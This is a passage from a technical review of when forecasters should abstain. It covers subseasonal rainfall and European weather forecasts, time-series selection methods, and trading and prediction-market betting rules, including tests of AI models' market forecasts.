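A weather service usually has to publish a forecast, so the workflow in *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* chooses between two, depending on whether conditions are favourable. Both predict rainfall in the contiguous United States three to four weeks ahead. One is the standard forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) model, routinely corrected for its average past errors. The other is the same model's forecast with machine-learning corrections based on past weather, recent weather and earlier forecasts.

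The study measures skill by how closely the forecast pattern of departures from normal matches the observed pattern. A perfect match scores 100%, and no relationship scores 0%. Over 2018–2021, the standard forecast scored 15.3% and the corrected one 20.9%.

To find out when the correction helps, the researchers considered conditions that forecasters can observe on the day, such as air-pressure patterns, sea ice, and the phase of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a belt of storms that moves east through the tropics. They grouped the dates by the value of each variable, usually into ten groups. They then used a method from game theory for dividing credit to estimate how much each variable contributed to the correction's advantage on each date. A variable counts as favourable when its value falls in a group where it helped about as often as in its best group. The workflow uses the corrected forecast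 when enough variables are favourable, and the standard one otherwise.

| Favourable variables required | Share of dates | Skill of corrected forecast | Skill of standard forecast on the same dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20.9% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 22.3% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 24.7% | 8.2% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 29.7% | 10.6% |
| 7 | 2.2% | 45.0% | 17.5% |

As the requirement rises from zero to four, the corrected forecast improves by about four points and the standard one gets worse by seven. Much of the widening gap therefore comes from dates on which the standard forecast is poor. The method selects such dates because it defines favourable conditions by the difference between the two forecasts. A forecaster deciding when to abstain would need to know when the corrected forecast is itself good.

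Requiring two favourable variables gave the best overall result. On the 19% of dates that did not meet this requirement, the figures in the table imply that the standard forecast scored about 24% and the corrected one about 15%. Switching to the standard forecast on those dates gives a combined score of about 22.7%, compared with 20.9% for always using the corrected forecast.

That improvement is likely to shrink on new dates, because the researchers chose the favourable groups and the requirement of two using the same 2018–2021 dates on which they measured the skill. The high score in the last row is even less reliable because it is based on only nine of the 418 forecast dates.

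### High confidence in European winter forecasts

*Deep Learning Meets Teleconnections* uses neural networks to predict which of four large-scale winter weather patterns will prevail over the North Atlantic and Europe in each of the next six weeks. Teleconnections are links between weather in distant places. The most complex network uses the patterns of the previous six weeks, maps of high-altitude Arctic winds, and maps of heat radiation from the tropics, which indicates storm activity.

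The table compares this network's forecasts with past forecasts from an ECMWF physical model. Accuracy here is the average of the hit rates for the four patterns, so always predicting the most common one would score 25%.

| Weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF model | 66% | 46% | 37% | 33% | 30% | 29% |
| Neural network | 28% | 30% | 31% | 33% | 33% | 30% |

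The network did slightly better than the physical model in weeks 5 and 6, but the comparison is rough because the network was tested on 2012–2023 and the physical model on 1980–2020. With accuracy this low, it would be useful to know whether the network's more confident forecasts are more accurate.

The researchers trained 100 copies of each network from different starting points, using a loss designed to keep the probabilities calibrated. To study the weather that preceded successful forecasts, they selected predictions with a probability in the top tenth, then kept only those that turned out to be correct. Nobody can apply this 90th-percentile rule in advance, and its hit rate is 100% by construction, so it does not measure forecasting skill.

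Selecting correct predictions also makes the weather patterns harder to interpret. The polar vortex, a ring of strong winds high above the Arctic, was weak three to nine weeks before confident, correct forecasts of Scandinavian blocking, a persistent area of high pressure. The same weakening appeared, less strongly, before blocking forecasts as a whole, right or wrong, but not before blocking events in general. The researchers suggest that a weak vortex is a long-range predictor of blocking. Another explanation is that the network tends to forecast blocking after a weak vortex. Its correct forecasts would then follow a weak vortex whether or not the vortex affects blocking. Telling these explanations apart would require the hit rate of all confident forecasts made after a weak vortex.

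### Large predicted changes and large errors

Most of the forecasts discussed so far predict categories or directions. Many time-series forecasts predict amounts, such as next month's visitor numbers, and the user cares how far off they are. For these forecasts, the size of the predicted change is a poor strength score.

In the normal model from earlier, a stronger signal makes the direction easier to forecast, but not the amount. The forecast is r × z, so the error is the noise term, √(1 − r²) × e, which does not depend on the signal z. With r = 0.5, the hit rate for direction rises from 50% when the signal is neutral to 96% when it is three standard deviations away, but the typical error in the amount is 0.87 standard deviations in both cases. A threshold on signal strength would therefore reduce coverage without making forecasts of the amount more accurate.

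If the noise varies, a threshold on the size of the predicted change can keep the less accurate forecasts. Suppose a hotel expects 1,000 guests in February, 1% more than in January, and its February forecasts are usually off by about 20. It expects 3,000 in April, when its forecasts are usually off by 500. With this threshold, the hotel would issue the April forecast and withhold the February one, although the February forecast is much more accurate.

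A better score estimates the error directly, as the σ of a controlled abstention network does. Three papers from 2026 propose other estimates, based on the recent history of the series, shapes that preceded bad forecasts, and the expected error at each step of a longer forecast.

### Predicting errors from recent history

Inácio and colleagues trained the second model to judge forecasts by learning from past errors. They make forecasts from many past dates in each series and record each forecast's error. Errors can vary widely in size between series, so they convert each one to a percentile within its own series. To do this, they divide the number of other forecasts with smaller errors by the total number of forecasts plus one. In a series with 19 forecasts, a forecast with a larger error than 12 of the others gets 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6.

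The second model then learns to predict this percentile from statistical features of the recent values, such as their trend and seasonal pattern. It uses the last 12 months for a six-month forecast and the last eight quarters for a four-quarter forecast. Because the percentile compares moments within a single series, it does not show which series are harder to predict than others.

Inácio and colleagues tested the method on series from the M1 and M3 forecasting competitions and on tourism data. They trained the second model on one collection, adapted it using earlier forecasts from another, and tested it on that second collection's latest forecasts. They measured error with sMAPE, which scales each error by the size of the forecast and actual values. The table shows the results for a neural network called NHITS, with thresholds meant to reject 20% of forecasts.

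| Test data | No abstention | Predicted percentile | Variability of recent errors | Width of prediction interval | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism, monthly | 0.307 | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.322 | 0.226 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 0.304 | 0.245 | 0.267 | 0.295 | 0.220 |
| M1, quarterly | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.107 | 0.050 |

Abstaining on the forecasts with the highest predicted percentiles reduced the error by 14%, 19% and 50%. With a second forecasting network, KAN, the reductions were 14%, 23% and 57%. The large gain on the M1 data was possible because the errors were uneven, with the worst fifth of NHITS forecasts accounting for about two-thirds of the total error. Errors were more evenly spread on the tourism series, but the method still captured more than half of the improvement that a perfect ranking would have given.

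Interval width was a poor guide to when to abstain. On the monthly tourism series, abstaining on the widest intervals increased the error from 0.307 to 0.322, and to 0.343 when the threshold was meant to reject 40%. The variability of recent errors, a much simpler score, was competitive with the predicted percentile. On M1 quarterly data it did better when the threshold was meant to reject only 5% or 10%, and with NHITS the difference between the two scores over all thresholds was small enough to be chance.

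The researchers set each threshold on earlier forecasts from the target collection, so the share rejected in the test could have differed from 20% and between methods. The methods may therefore not have been compared at exactly equal coverage.

### Matching shapes that preceded bad forecasts

Tomar, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *Shapelets-Enriched Selective Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, look for signs of an unreliable forecast in the shape of a series. A time-series foundation model is a large pre-trained model that can forecast series that were not in its training data. A shapelet is a short stretch of a series with a characteristic shape, such as a steep fall followed by a spike.

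The method runs the foundation model, Tiny Time Mixers, on a validation set from the new data. It learns a small set of shapelets from the cases whose error was more than two standard deviations above the average. For each test case, it measures how closely the recent history matches any of these shapelets, ignoring differences in level and scale. It then discards the 20% of test cases with the closest matches.

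Tomar and colleagues report that this reduced the mean squared error by an average of 22% across six data sets. However, they counted the error of each discarded forecast as zero and divided by the total number of cases. Discarding 20% of forecasts at random therefore also cuts the reported error by about 20%, as their comparison shows. Dividing the reported error by 0.8 gives the selective risk, as in the table for the foundation model with no further training on the new data.

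| Data | Error on all forecasts | Reported error, 20% discarded | Error on forecasts kept | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer 1, hourly | 0.0524 | 0.0439 | 0.0549 | +5% |
| Transformer 2, hourly | 0.1306 | 0.1002 | 0.1253 | −4% |
| Transformer 1, every 15 minutes | 0.0275 | 0.0221 | 0.0276 | 0% |
| Transformer 2, every 15 minutes | 0.0765 | 0.0644 | 0.0805 | +5% |
| Exchange rates | 0.0790 | 0.0492 | 0.0615 | −22% |
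| Road traffic | 0.1766 | 0.1407 | 0.1759 | 0% |

The average reduction is about 3%, almost entirely from the exchange-rate data. On three of the four sets where the model forecasts the temperature of electrical transformers, the method did the same as or worse than discarding forecasts at random.

The exchange-rate result changed little when Tomar and colleagues varied the error level that defined a bad validation forecast. In these tests, which used a version of the model trained further on the new data, the reduction in error at 80% coverage stayed between 15% and 22%. But the largest errors came in a few peaks during 2016, so the gain may reflect a small number of episodes.

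On the hourly data for the first transformer, the shapelets missed two large error peaks in January 2018. Tomar and colleagues attribute this to a change in the data between the validation and test periods. This is a general weakness of the approach, because a library built from past failures will lack kinds that have not yet occurred.

### Forecasts over several steps

A forecast often covers many future steps at once, such as the next 14 days. If a model abstained on each day separately, it might forecast Monday, Tuesday and Friday and leave a gap between them. Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horion Time series Forecasting*, worked out the best way to abstain while keeping each forecast in one piece. They consider three versions:

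- With full abstention, the model forecasts all the steps or none.
- With partial abstention, it forecasts from the first step up to a point that it chooses for each series.
- With interval abstention, it forecasts any unbroken run of steps, such as days 3 to 9. This suits cases where the near future is the hard part, like traffic just after a crash.

In each version, the goal is to minimize the average error per issued step while issuing at least a set share of all steps. Let ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on be the expected errors at each step, given the history of the series. The theorem for full abstention is simple: issue the forecast if the sum of the expected errors is below a threshold. For interval abstention, the best choice is the start s and end e that minimize

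(ρₛ − γ) + (ρₛ₊₁ − γ) + … + (ρₑ − γ),

or no forecast at all if every possible sum is positive. Partial abstention uses the same formula with s fixed at 1. The number γ acts as a credit for each step issued, and it is the same for every series.

Stradiotti and colleagues show that γ is the sum of two parts. The first is the average error per issued step under the best rule. Without a coverage target, another step would be worth issuing only if its error were below this average. The second is the extra error the forecaster must accept to meet the target, which is zero when the target makes no difference.

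Here is an invented example with two series, six steps each and γ = 4.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error, series A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Expected error, series B | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

If the threshold on the total for full abstention is 24 (six times γ), series A passes with a total of 19 and series B fails with 27.

| Version | Steps issued for A | Steps issued for B | Coverage | Average error per issued step |
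|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1–6 | none | 50% | 3.2 |
| Partial | 1–5 | none | 42% | 2.6 |
| Interval | 1–5 | 3–5 | 67% | 2.5 |

For series A, partial abstention includes step 3, even though its expected error is above γ, because steps 4 and 5 more than offset it. For series B, partial abstention has to start with the two worst steps, and the good steps that follow cannot offset them. Interval abstention skips the two worst steps, and so achieves the highest coverage and the lowest error.

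In practice, a neural network estimates the expected errors, with one output for the forecast and another for the variance at each step. The algorithm then searches for the γ that gives the target coverage on a separate set of series. This search needs only the estimated variances, so it can use series whose outcomes are not yet known. The procedure controls how many steps the model forecasts, but it does not guarantee any level of accuracy, unlike the methods in the previous section that start from a target error rate.

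Stradiotti and colleagues tested the method on 24 data sets with 380 to 38,400 series, forecasting 6 to 50 steps ahead at target coverages from 70% to 95%. For full abstention, they compared it with three other ways of measuring uncertainty. Two use the width of prediction intervals, and the third, dropout, measures how much the forecast varies when the network randomly switches off some of its units.

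Their version had a lower selective risk than all three rivals on 22 of the 24 data sets. On average, its risk was 14% lower than with either interval method and 19% lower than with dropout. Each rival was a separately trained network with its own loss, so some of this advantage may come from better forecasts rather than better abstention. These percentages compare different ways of abstaining, so they do not show how much abstaining reduces error compared with issuing every forecast.

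Full, partial and interval abstention can be compared more cleanly because they share one network and one set of variance estimates. Partial abstention reduced selective risk by 7% compared with full abstention, and interval abstention reduced it by another 2%. The second gain is small because uncertainty usually grows the further ahead the model forecasts, so the best interval normally begins at the first step. Interval abstention made a larger difference on two data sets, where the interval began after the first step in nearly 40% of the test series.

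All three versions beat a simple rule that issues forecasts for the same number of early steps in every series. This rule accounts for distant steps being harder to predict, but not for differences between series.

### Selectors on new data

A model that decides when to abstain may itself fail when the data change. Of the 2026 methods, only that of Inácio and colleagues was directly tested for this. On later forecasts from the collection it was trained on, the predicted percentiles had a rank correlation with the actual errors of between 0.71 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ordering. When they trained the second model on M3 monthly series and applied it to M1 monthly series without adapting it, the correlation fell to 0.63 for one forecasting network and 0.57 for the other.

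That ranking is still useful, and better than the 0.54 from the variability of recent errors. In some of the other transfers, however, the simpler score ranked the forecasts better until the researchers adapted the second model, using the 30% of forecast dates in the new collection for which outcomes were already known. Adapting the model improved its ranking in every case.

Interval width was the worst signal of reliability. On the monthly tourism series, its correlations with error were −0.27 and −0.25, so forecasts with wider intervals tended to have smaller errors, and abstaining on them removed some of the best forecasts.

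Stradiotti and colleagues split each data set at random into training, calibration and test series, so all three came from the same source. Their theorems assume this, and they leave unfamiliar series to future work. Their method could estimate a small variance for a series unlike any in the training data and accept it. Tomar and colleagues take their shapelets from the new domain's own validation data, so their method needs past outcomes from that domain before it can start.

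## What a higher hit rate is worth in trading and betting

Traders and bettors want profit, and the hit rate is only part of what determines it. A trader who gains $1 from each correct forecast and loses $2 from each wrong one has to be right two-thirds of the time to break even. If the amounts are reversed, being right a third of the time is enough. In general,

break-even hit rate = average loss ÷ (average gain + average loss).

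A threshold can raise the hit rate and still leave the trader worse off, because it reduces the number of bets, and the bets that remain may lose more when they fail or pay less when they succeed.

### The value of the bets given up

We can use the normal model from earlier to estimate how much the skipped bets matter. Suppose the correlation r between signal and outcome is 0.1, and a trader can make one independent bet on each of the 250 trading days in a year. Each bet is one unit in the direction of the signal, so the trader gains the size of the move if the direction is right and loses it if the direction is wrong. The expected profit on a signal z is r|z|, measured in standard deviations of the outcome.

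Profit alone is a poor way to compare trading methods, because a trader can double it by doubling every bet, which also doubles the possible losses. The usual measure divides profit by its standard deviation. Traders call this the Sharpe ratio when they apply it to returns above the risk-free interest rate. If the bets are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of their number, so for N cases and a small r,

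ratio ≈ r√N × √coverage × (average |z| of the bets made).

With no threshold, the average |z| is 0.80 and the ratio is 0.80 × r√N. Keeping only the strongest half of the signals raises the average |z| to 1.27 but halves the number of bets, so the ratio is 1.27 × √0.5 × r√N, or 0.90 × r√N. Keeping only the strongest tenth raises the average |z| to 2.06, but the ratio falls to 2.06 × √0.1 × r√N, or 0.65 × r√N. If the trader instead makes every bet and sizes each one in proportion to its signal, the ratio is r√N.

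| Bets made | Number | Hit rate | Total profit | Profit ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, equal size | 250 | 53.2% | 19.9 | 1.26 |
| Strongest half | 125 | 55.1% | 15.9 | 1.42 |
| Strongest tenth | 25 | 58.2% | 5.2 | 1.03 |
| Strongest hundredth | 2 or 3 | 61.4% | 0.7 | 0.46 |
| All, sized by signal | 250 | 53.2% | 25.0 | 1.58 |

The strictest threshold has the highest hit rate but the worst result. Among thresholds with equal bets, keeping about 54% of the signals gives the best ratio. Sizing every bet by its signal does better than any of these thresholds, despite having the lowest hit rate in the table, because weak signals are still worth small bets that a threshold would exclude.

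The r√N in the last row is a well-known formula in investment management. Richard Grinold published it in 1989 as the "fundamental law of active management". It states that an investor's information ratio, the average return above a benchmark divided by its standard deviation, is roughly

information ratio = skill × √breadth,

where skill is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and breadth is the number of independent bets per year. An investor who makes a tenth as many bets needs each one to be √10, or 3.2, times as good. In the normal model, the strongest tenth of signals are only 2.6 times as profitable per bet as the full set.

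Breadth is the number of independent bets. A hundred forecasts that different copper-mining shares will rise on the same day depend mostly on the price of copper, so they are closer to one bet than to a hundred. A threshold that drops 90 of them may cost the investor very little.

### Costs and the no-trade zone

The calculation changes when each bet has a cost. Traders pay fees, buy at a slightly higher price than they could sell at, and can push the price against themselves with a large order. If a bet costs c, in the same units as the outcome, the expected profit on a signal z is r|z| − c. This is positive only if

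|z| > c ÷ r.

Signals between −c/r and +c/r form a no-trade zone. With r = 0.1 and a cost c equal to a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation, the zone runs from −1 to +1 and contains 68% of signals. If r is 0.05, the zone is twice as wide and contains 95% of signals.

| Bets made | Total profit after costs | Profit ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All, equal size | −5.1 | −0.32 |
| Strongest half | 3.4 | 0.30 |
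| Signals of 1 or more (32% of cases) | 4.2 | 0.47 |
| Strongest tenth | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| Strongest hundredth | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Signals of 1 or more, with bet size \|z\| − 1 | 3.8 | 0.61 |

A trader who acts on every signal now loses money, so the trader needs a threshold. The most profitable threshold is c/r. The ratio is best at a somewhat higher threshold, which keeps about 15% of signals, because bets just outside the no-trade zone add risk and almost no profit. Scaling the bets still beats a plain threshold, but their size now grows from zero at the edge of the zone.

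The no-trade zone depends on the cost of trading and the quality of the signal. A trader who sets the threshold to reach a target hit rate, such as 60%, ignores both and may trade far too little where trading costs are low or too much where they are high.

### Metals futures from 2011 to 2019

Chalkidis and Savani turned their half-hourly forecasts of metals futures, described earlier, into a trading strategy. The data cover 97,482 intervals for gold, copper, palladium, platinum and silver, from February 2011 to May 2019. They trained four kinds of model on 5, 8, 20 or 27 input features. The smallest set covers recent prices and trading volume, and the largest adds moving averages, the volume traded at different prices, and signs of aggressive buying or selling.

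Each model predicted either two outcomes, up or down, or three, with "flat" for small moves. The strategy held the metal for the next half hour after an "up" forecast, bet on a fall after a "down" forecast, and held nothing when the model predicted "flat" or abstained.

Abstaining raised accuracy in all 32 comparisons, some of which are shown below. The Sharpe ratios allow for slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price they get. Chalkidis and Savani set it at 0.3 ticks per contract traded, where a tick is the smallest amount a price can move.

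| Model | Accuracy on all cases | Selective accuracy | Coverage | Sharpe ratio, all cases | Sharpe ratio, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes: LSTM, 27 features | 53.66% | 56.52% | 38% | −0.69 | −0.43 |
| Two outcomes: logistic regression, 5 features | 53.24% | 54.64% | 63% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Two outcomes: feed-forward network, 5 features | 52.67% | 55.24% | 37% | −0.35 | 0.33 |
| Three outcomes: logistic regression, 8 features | 46.12% | 63.00% | 18% | −0.97 | 0.03 |
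| Three outcomes: random forest, 20 features | 42.71% | 49.35% | 25% | −1.03 | 0.57 |

The LSTM, a neural network that reads data in sequence, had the highest selective accuracy of the two-outcome models. Its improvement is almost exactly what the normal model implies, which is that a forecaster who is right 53.66% of the time overall should be right about 56.5% of the time on the strongest 38% of signals. The strategy still lost money after slippage.

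The three-outcome logistic regression was right 63% of the time and barely broke even. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right less than half the time but had the best Sharpe ratio of any model in the test. Accuracy was a poor guide to profit for several reasons.

A correct forecast of "flat" counts as a hit but earns nothing, since the strategy holds no position. For logistic regression with five features, Chalkidis and Savani report that 49% of all intervals were flat, as were 46% of those on which the model abstained. That implies that about 61% of the intervals it forecast were flat. Its selective accuracy was 58.6%, so always answering "flat" on the same intervals would have scored about as well without making a trade. They do not give this breakdown for the model that reached 63%, but correct "flat" forecasts probably inflated its accuracy too.

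Accuracy doesn't account for the size of price moves, so a model that is usually right can still lose money on a few large ones. Chalkidis and Savani chose each threshold to maximize the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of classification quality that leaves out the size of moves and trading costs. They suggest tuning the models directly on trading results instead.

Abstaining can also increase trading costs. If a model forecasts "up" for three half-hours in a row, the strategy buys once and sells once. If the model abstains in the middle half-hour, the strategy sells and buys back, and pays slippage on two extra trades. This may be why selection lowered the Sharpe ratio of the two-outcome logistic regression with five features from 0.16 to 0.02, even though it raised the model's accuracy.

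Selection still improved the Sharpe ratio in 29 of the 32 comparisons. After slippage, 11 of the 32 selective strategies made money, compared with two of the 32 that never abstained. Most of the improvements reduced large losses to small ones. The random forest's 0.57 was the best of 64 results, so part of it may be luck.

### When only the top of the ranking pays

In the normal model, the strongest tenth of signals earn about a quarter of the total profit before costs. A strict threshold would give up much less profit if nearly all of it came from the strongest signals. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) describes a possible example.

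On each trading day from April 2025 to January 2026, researchers asked a leading AI model to search the web and score every share in the Russell 1000, an index of the largest US companies, from −5 to +5. They collected the scores overnight, before the market opened, so the model could not know the next day's returns. Across all shares and days, the correlation between the score and the next day's return was 0.00. By the fundamental law of active management, such a signal is worthless to someone who bets on every share.

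The 20 highest-scoring shares nevertheless returned about 50% over the period, compared with 26% for the index. When Chen and Pu sorted the shares into 50 groups of about 20, the top group returned about 0.18% a day more than its exposure to standard risk factors would predict. This advantage shrank to almost nothing by ranks 80 to 120. The lowest-ranked shares did not reliably do worse than average, so betting against them would have added risk and cost without a dependable profit.

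Trading costs seem too small to cancel the advantage. On an average day, 57% of the 20 shares were new, but the gap between buying and selling prices was only about 0.02% for these large companies. Chen and Pu estimate trading costs at less than a tenth of the daily advantage.

There are other reasons for caution. The test covers 158 trading days during a strong market. The portfolio gave more weight to larger companies, so a few very large ones may account for much of the gain. The paper also reports inconsistent figures for the same portfolio, with a daily advantage of 0.184% and a Sharpe ratio of 2.43 in the text but 0.334% and 3.23 in the tables.

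*FinAbstain* (Torres, Cheng and Huang, 2026) proposes a system that would decide when to act on such signals. Several AI agents would separately assess company filings, news and price data. A controller would then combine their disagreement, contradictions in the evidence and other warning signs into one uncertainty score. If the score was too high, the system could look for more evidence, abstain, take a smaller position, or pass the case to a person. Taking a smaller position fits the result above that scaling bets is usually better than dropping them. Torres and colleagues made up all their results, including an accuracy of 68.8% at 72% coverage, to illustrate the design.

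### Betting against a market price

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. A trader who thinks the event is more likely than that buys the "yes" contract, and one who thinks it is less likely buys "no". The edge is the gap between the trader's probability and the market price.

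For a contract that pays $1 if the forecast is right, the break-even hit rate equals the price. Someone who buys at 10 cents and is right 15% of the time makes a 50% return before costs, while someone who buys at 90 cents and is right 85% of the time loses money. A threshold that favours expensive contracts would therefore raise the hit rate without increasing the trader's profit.

As elsewhere, costs create a no-trade zone. *PredictionMarketBench*, a test for AI trading agents, gives its agents the fee rules of Kalshi, a US prediction market. According to *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a trader who accepts an existing offer pays

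fee = 7% × price × (1 − price),

which is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. Traders who post an offer and wait for someone to accept it pay a quarter as much. Suppose "yes" costs 52 cents and "no" costs 51 cents. Buying "yes" makes sense only if the event's probability is above 53.75%, and buying "no" only if it is below 47.25%. A trader whose estimate lies in between should do nothing.

### Large disagreements are often wrong and sometimes pay

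An edge threshold selects the cases where a forecaster disagrees most with the market, but a large disagreement can mean either that the market is wrong or that the forecaster is. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) use an event with three possible outcomes to show that even a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can lose money by betting on the largest disagreement.

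| Outcome | Forecaster | Market price | True probability | Disagreement | Expected profit per contract, betting on the forecaster's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 10 cents | 5% | +51 points | −5 cents |
| B | 39% | 89 cents | 10% | −50 points | +79 cents |
| C | 0% | 1 cent | 85% | −1 point | −84 cents |

The forecaster's probabilities are closer to the truth overall than the market's, as measured by squared error, though both are badly wrong about C. The two disagree most about A, but buying A at 10 cents loses 5 cents on average, half the stake. The forecaster's advantage is in knowing that B is overpriced.

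Gu and colleagues' solution is to bet on every outcome, with the number of contracts proportional to the disagreement. Here that means 0.51 contracts on A, 0.50 against B and 0.01 against C, for an expected profit of about 36 cents. For an event with two outcomes, the reason it works fits in one line. Let p be the forecaster's probability, q the price, and y the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Someone who buys p − q contracts, with a negative number meaning "no" contracts, makes

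profit = (p − q)(y − q) = ½ × [(y − q)² − (y − p)² + (p − q)²].

The first two terms in the brackets are the squared errors of the market and the forecaster, whose averages are their Brier scores. The third is the squared disagreement between them. A forecaster with a better Brier score than the market is therefore certain to profit, before costs, over the same set of bets. A forecaster with a worse score can also profit if the average squared disagreement is large enough to offset this. Gu and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of outcomes and for other scoring rules, with a deduction for the bets' effect on the price. They also prove that any essentially different betting rule can have a negative expected profit for some forecaster who is better than the market.

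They then tested betting rules on 94,453 past forecasts by 18 AI models, using recorded buying and selling prices and assuming the bets would not move them. Only five models had better Brier scores than the market. The table gives their returns under three rules. The last two columns come from subtracting the differences that Gu and colleagues report.

| Model | Bets scaled to disagreement | Equal bets on every market | Only the largest disagreement in each event |
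|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | +39% | +9% | +9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +29% | +2% | −19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt A | +28% | +2% | −9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +27% | +4% | −13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +26% | +6% | −33% |

Betting only on the largest disagreement was the worst strategy for four of the five models. The fifth still made 9% from it, but could have made 39% by scaling its bets. Among the 13 models that were less accurate than the market, scaling clearly beat the largest-disagreement rule for five, but its advantage for the other eight could have been chance. One version of GPT-5.5 made 17% with scaled bets even though its Brier score was worse than the market's, because its disagreements were large enough to make up for its errors.

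In a separate analysis of 12 models, mostly older ones, Gu and colleagues compared hit rates at different levels of disagreement. For seven of the models, including GPT-5.2, the hit rate fell from over 50% at small disagreements to below 30% at about 50 points. For these seven, stronger signals were less likely to be right, unlike in most of the earlier examples.

But these bets also have a lower break-even point, because a forecaster who disagrees with the market by at least 70 points is buying a contract that costs 30 cents or less. At disagreements of 70 to 90 points, the seven models won 7% of their bets and lost 57% of the money they staked. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 won 10.5% of such bets and made a 198% return, but the sample is small, since fewer than one in 200 of their bets involved disagreements this large.

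One winning bet can pay for many losing ones. In January 2026, the market price implied a 98% chance of more than two inches of rain in Dallas that month. Gemini 3 put the chance at 22%, partly because less than half an inch had fallen by the 23rd. The "no" contract cost 5 cents and paid $1, and the 95-cent profit was enough to cover 19 losing bets of the same size.

Gu and colleagues also ran a live test with Gemini 3 and $200 on Kalshi over 26 days. The system made 1,605 forecasts and placed 396 orders, of which 236 went through. It won only 50.9% of the time but ended with $360.67, a return of 80%. The result is encouraging, but it depends heavily on a few trades, since the return falls to 24% without the three best and three worst.

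### Where the market is uncertain

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) tested in *TimeSeek* whether the value of disagreeing with a market depends on how strongly the market favors one outcome. They asked ten AI models to forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, without showing them the price. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the models, differed from the market price by more than 20 points in 303 of the 750 forecasts it made with web search.

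| Market price | Cases | Share won by Claude's side | Brier score compared with the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% ("toss-up") | 68 | 80.9% | 48% better |
| 30–40% or 60–70% ("hard") | 52 | 65.4% | 17% better |
| Below 10% or above 90% ("easy") | 81 | 19.8% | 72% worse |

Judged by hit rate or Brier score, Claude should bet on toss-ups and defer to the market when it is nearly certain, but a trader could have made money before costs on both kinds of bet. In the easy markets, Claude always took the unlikely side, so its contracts cost at most 10 cents. Buying one contract in each of the 81 cases would have cost at most $8.10, and the 16 winners would have paid $16, nearly doubling the money. In the toss-up markets, 68 contracts at up to 60 cents would have cost at most $40.80 and paid $55, a return of at least 34%.

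Both results can be true because the Brier score and the return measure different things. With the market price at 5%, Claude might have put the chance at 60% when the true chance was nearer 20%. Claude's forecast would be worse than the market's, but Claude would still be right that the contract was too cheap. This effect corresponds to the squared-disagreement term in Gu and colleagues' formula.

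Sixteen wins are weak evidence for a strategy, however. The same market can appear up to five times in the data, so the 16 may come from only a few events. Costs also take up a larger share of the price of cheap contracts. On a 5-cent contract, Kalshi's fee is about 7% of the price, and a one-cent gap between buying and selling prices is another 20%. Lee and colleagues do not treat the pattern as a tested trading rule.

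### A five-point edge filter

The simplest edge threshold is a fixed one, such as betting only when the edge is above five percentage points. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, compared this rule with others on past decisions by Raven-Agent, their trading system for the prediction market Polymarket. Every rule used the same forecasts and prices, so only the choice and size of the bets differed. They used current market prices to value bets on unfinished events.

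| Rule | Bets | Return | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| $10 only if the edge is above five points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| Every positive edge, dollars in proportion to the edge | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, $10 each | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Raven-Agent's filters and bet sizes | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

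The five-point filter made almost no difference. It removed ten bets, which together lost $17 of the $100 staked on them, but the remaining 48 still lost money. Raven-Agent's own filters reject bets for other reasons, such as outdated prices, low confidence, too few people to trade with, or too much money already staked on the same event.

A trader can also rank bets by expected return per month instead of by edge. Suppose two contracts each cost 50 cents. One has an edge of five points and pays out in ten days, and the other has an edge of 20 points and pays out in 200 days. Their expected returns are 10% and 40%, but per month they are 30% and 6%. An edge threshold of ten points would keep only the slower contract.

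Scaling bets to the edge did worst in Wang and colleagues' test but best in Gu and colleagues' test. Forecast quality probably explains much of the difference. The forecasts in Wang and colleagues' test had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. With forecasts that poor, the bets with the largest estimated edges are likely to be the ones where the forecast is most wrong.

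The two tests also sized bets differently. Gu and colleagues made the number of contracts proportional to the edge, while Wang and colleagues made the amount of money proportional to it. For the same 20-point edge, Wang and colleagues' rule puts as much money into a 10-cent contract as into a 50-cent one, so it buys five times as many of the 10-cent contracts. It therefore bets more heavily on long shots than Gu and colleagues' rule does, and an overconfident forecaster can repeatedly lose the whole stake on those bets.

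Raven-Agent bases its bet sizes on the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of a trader's money that makes it grow fastest in the long run:

share to bet = (p − q) ÷ (1 − q).

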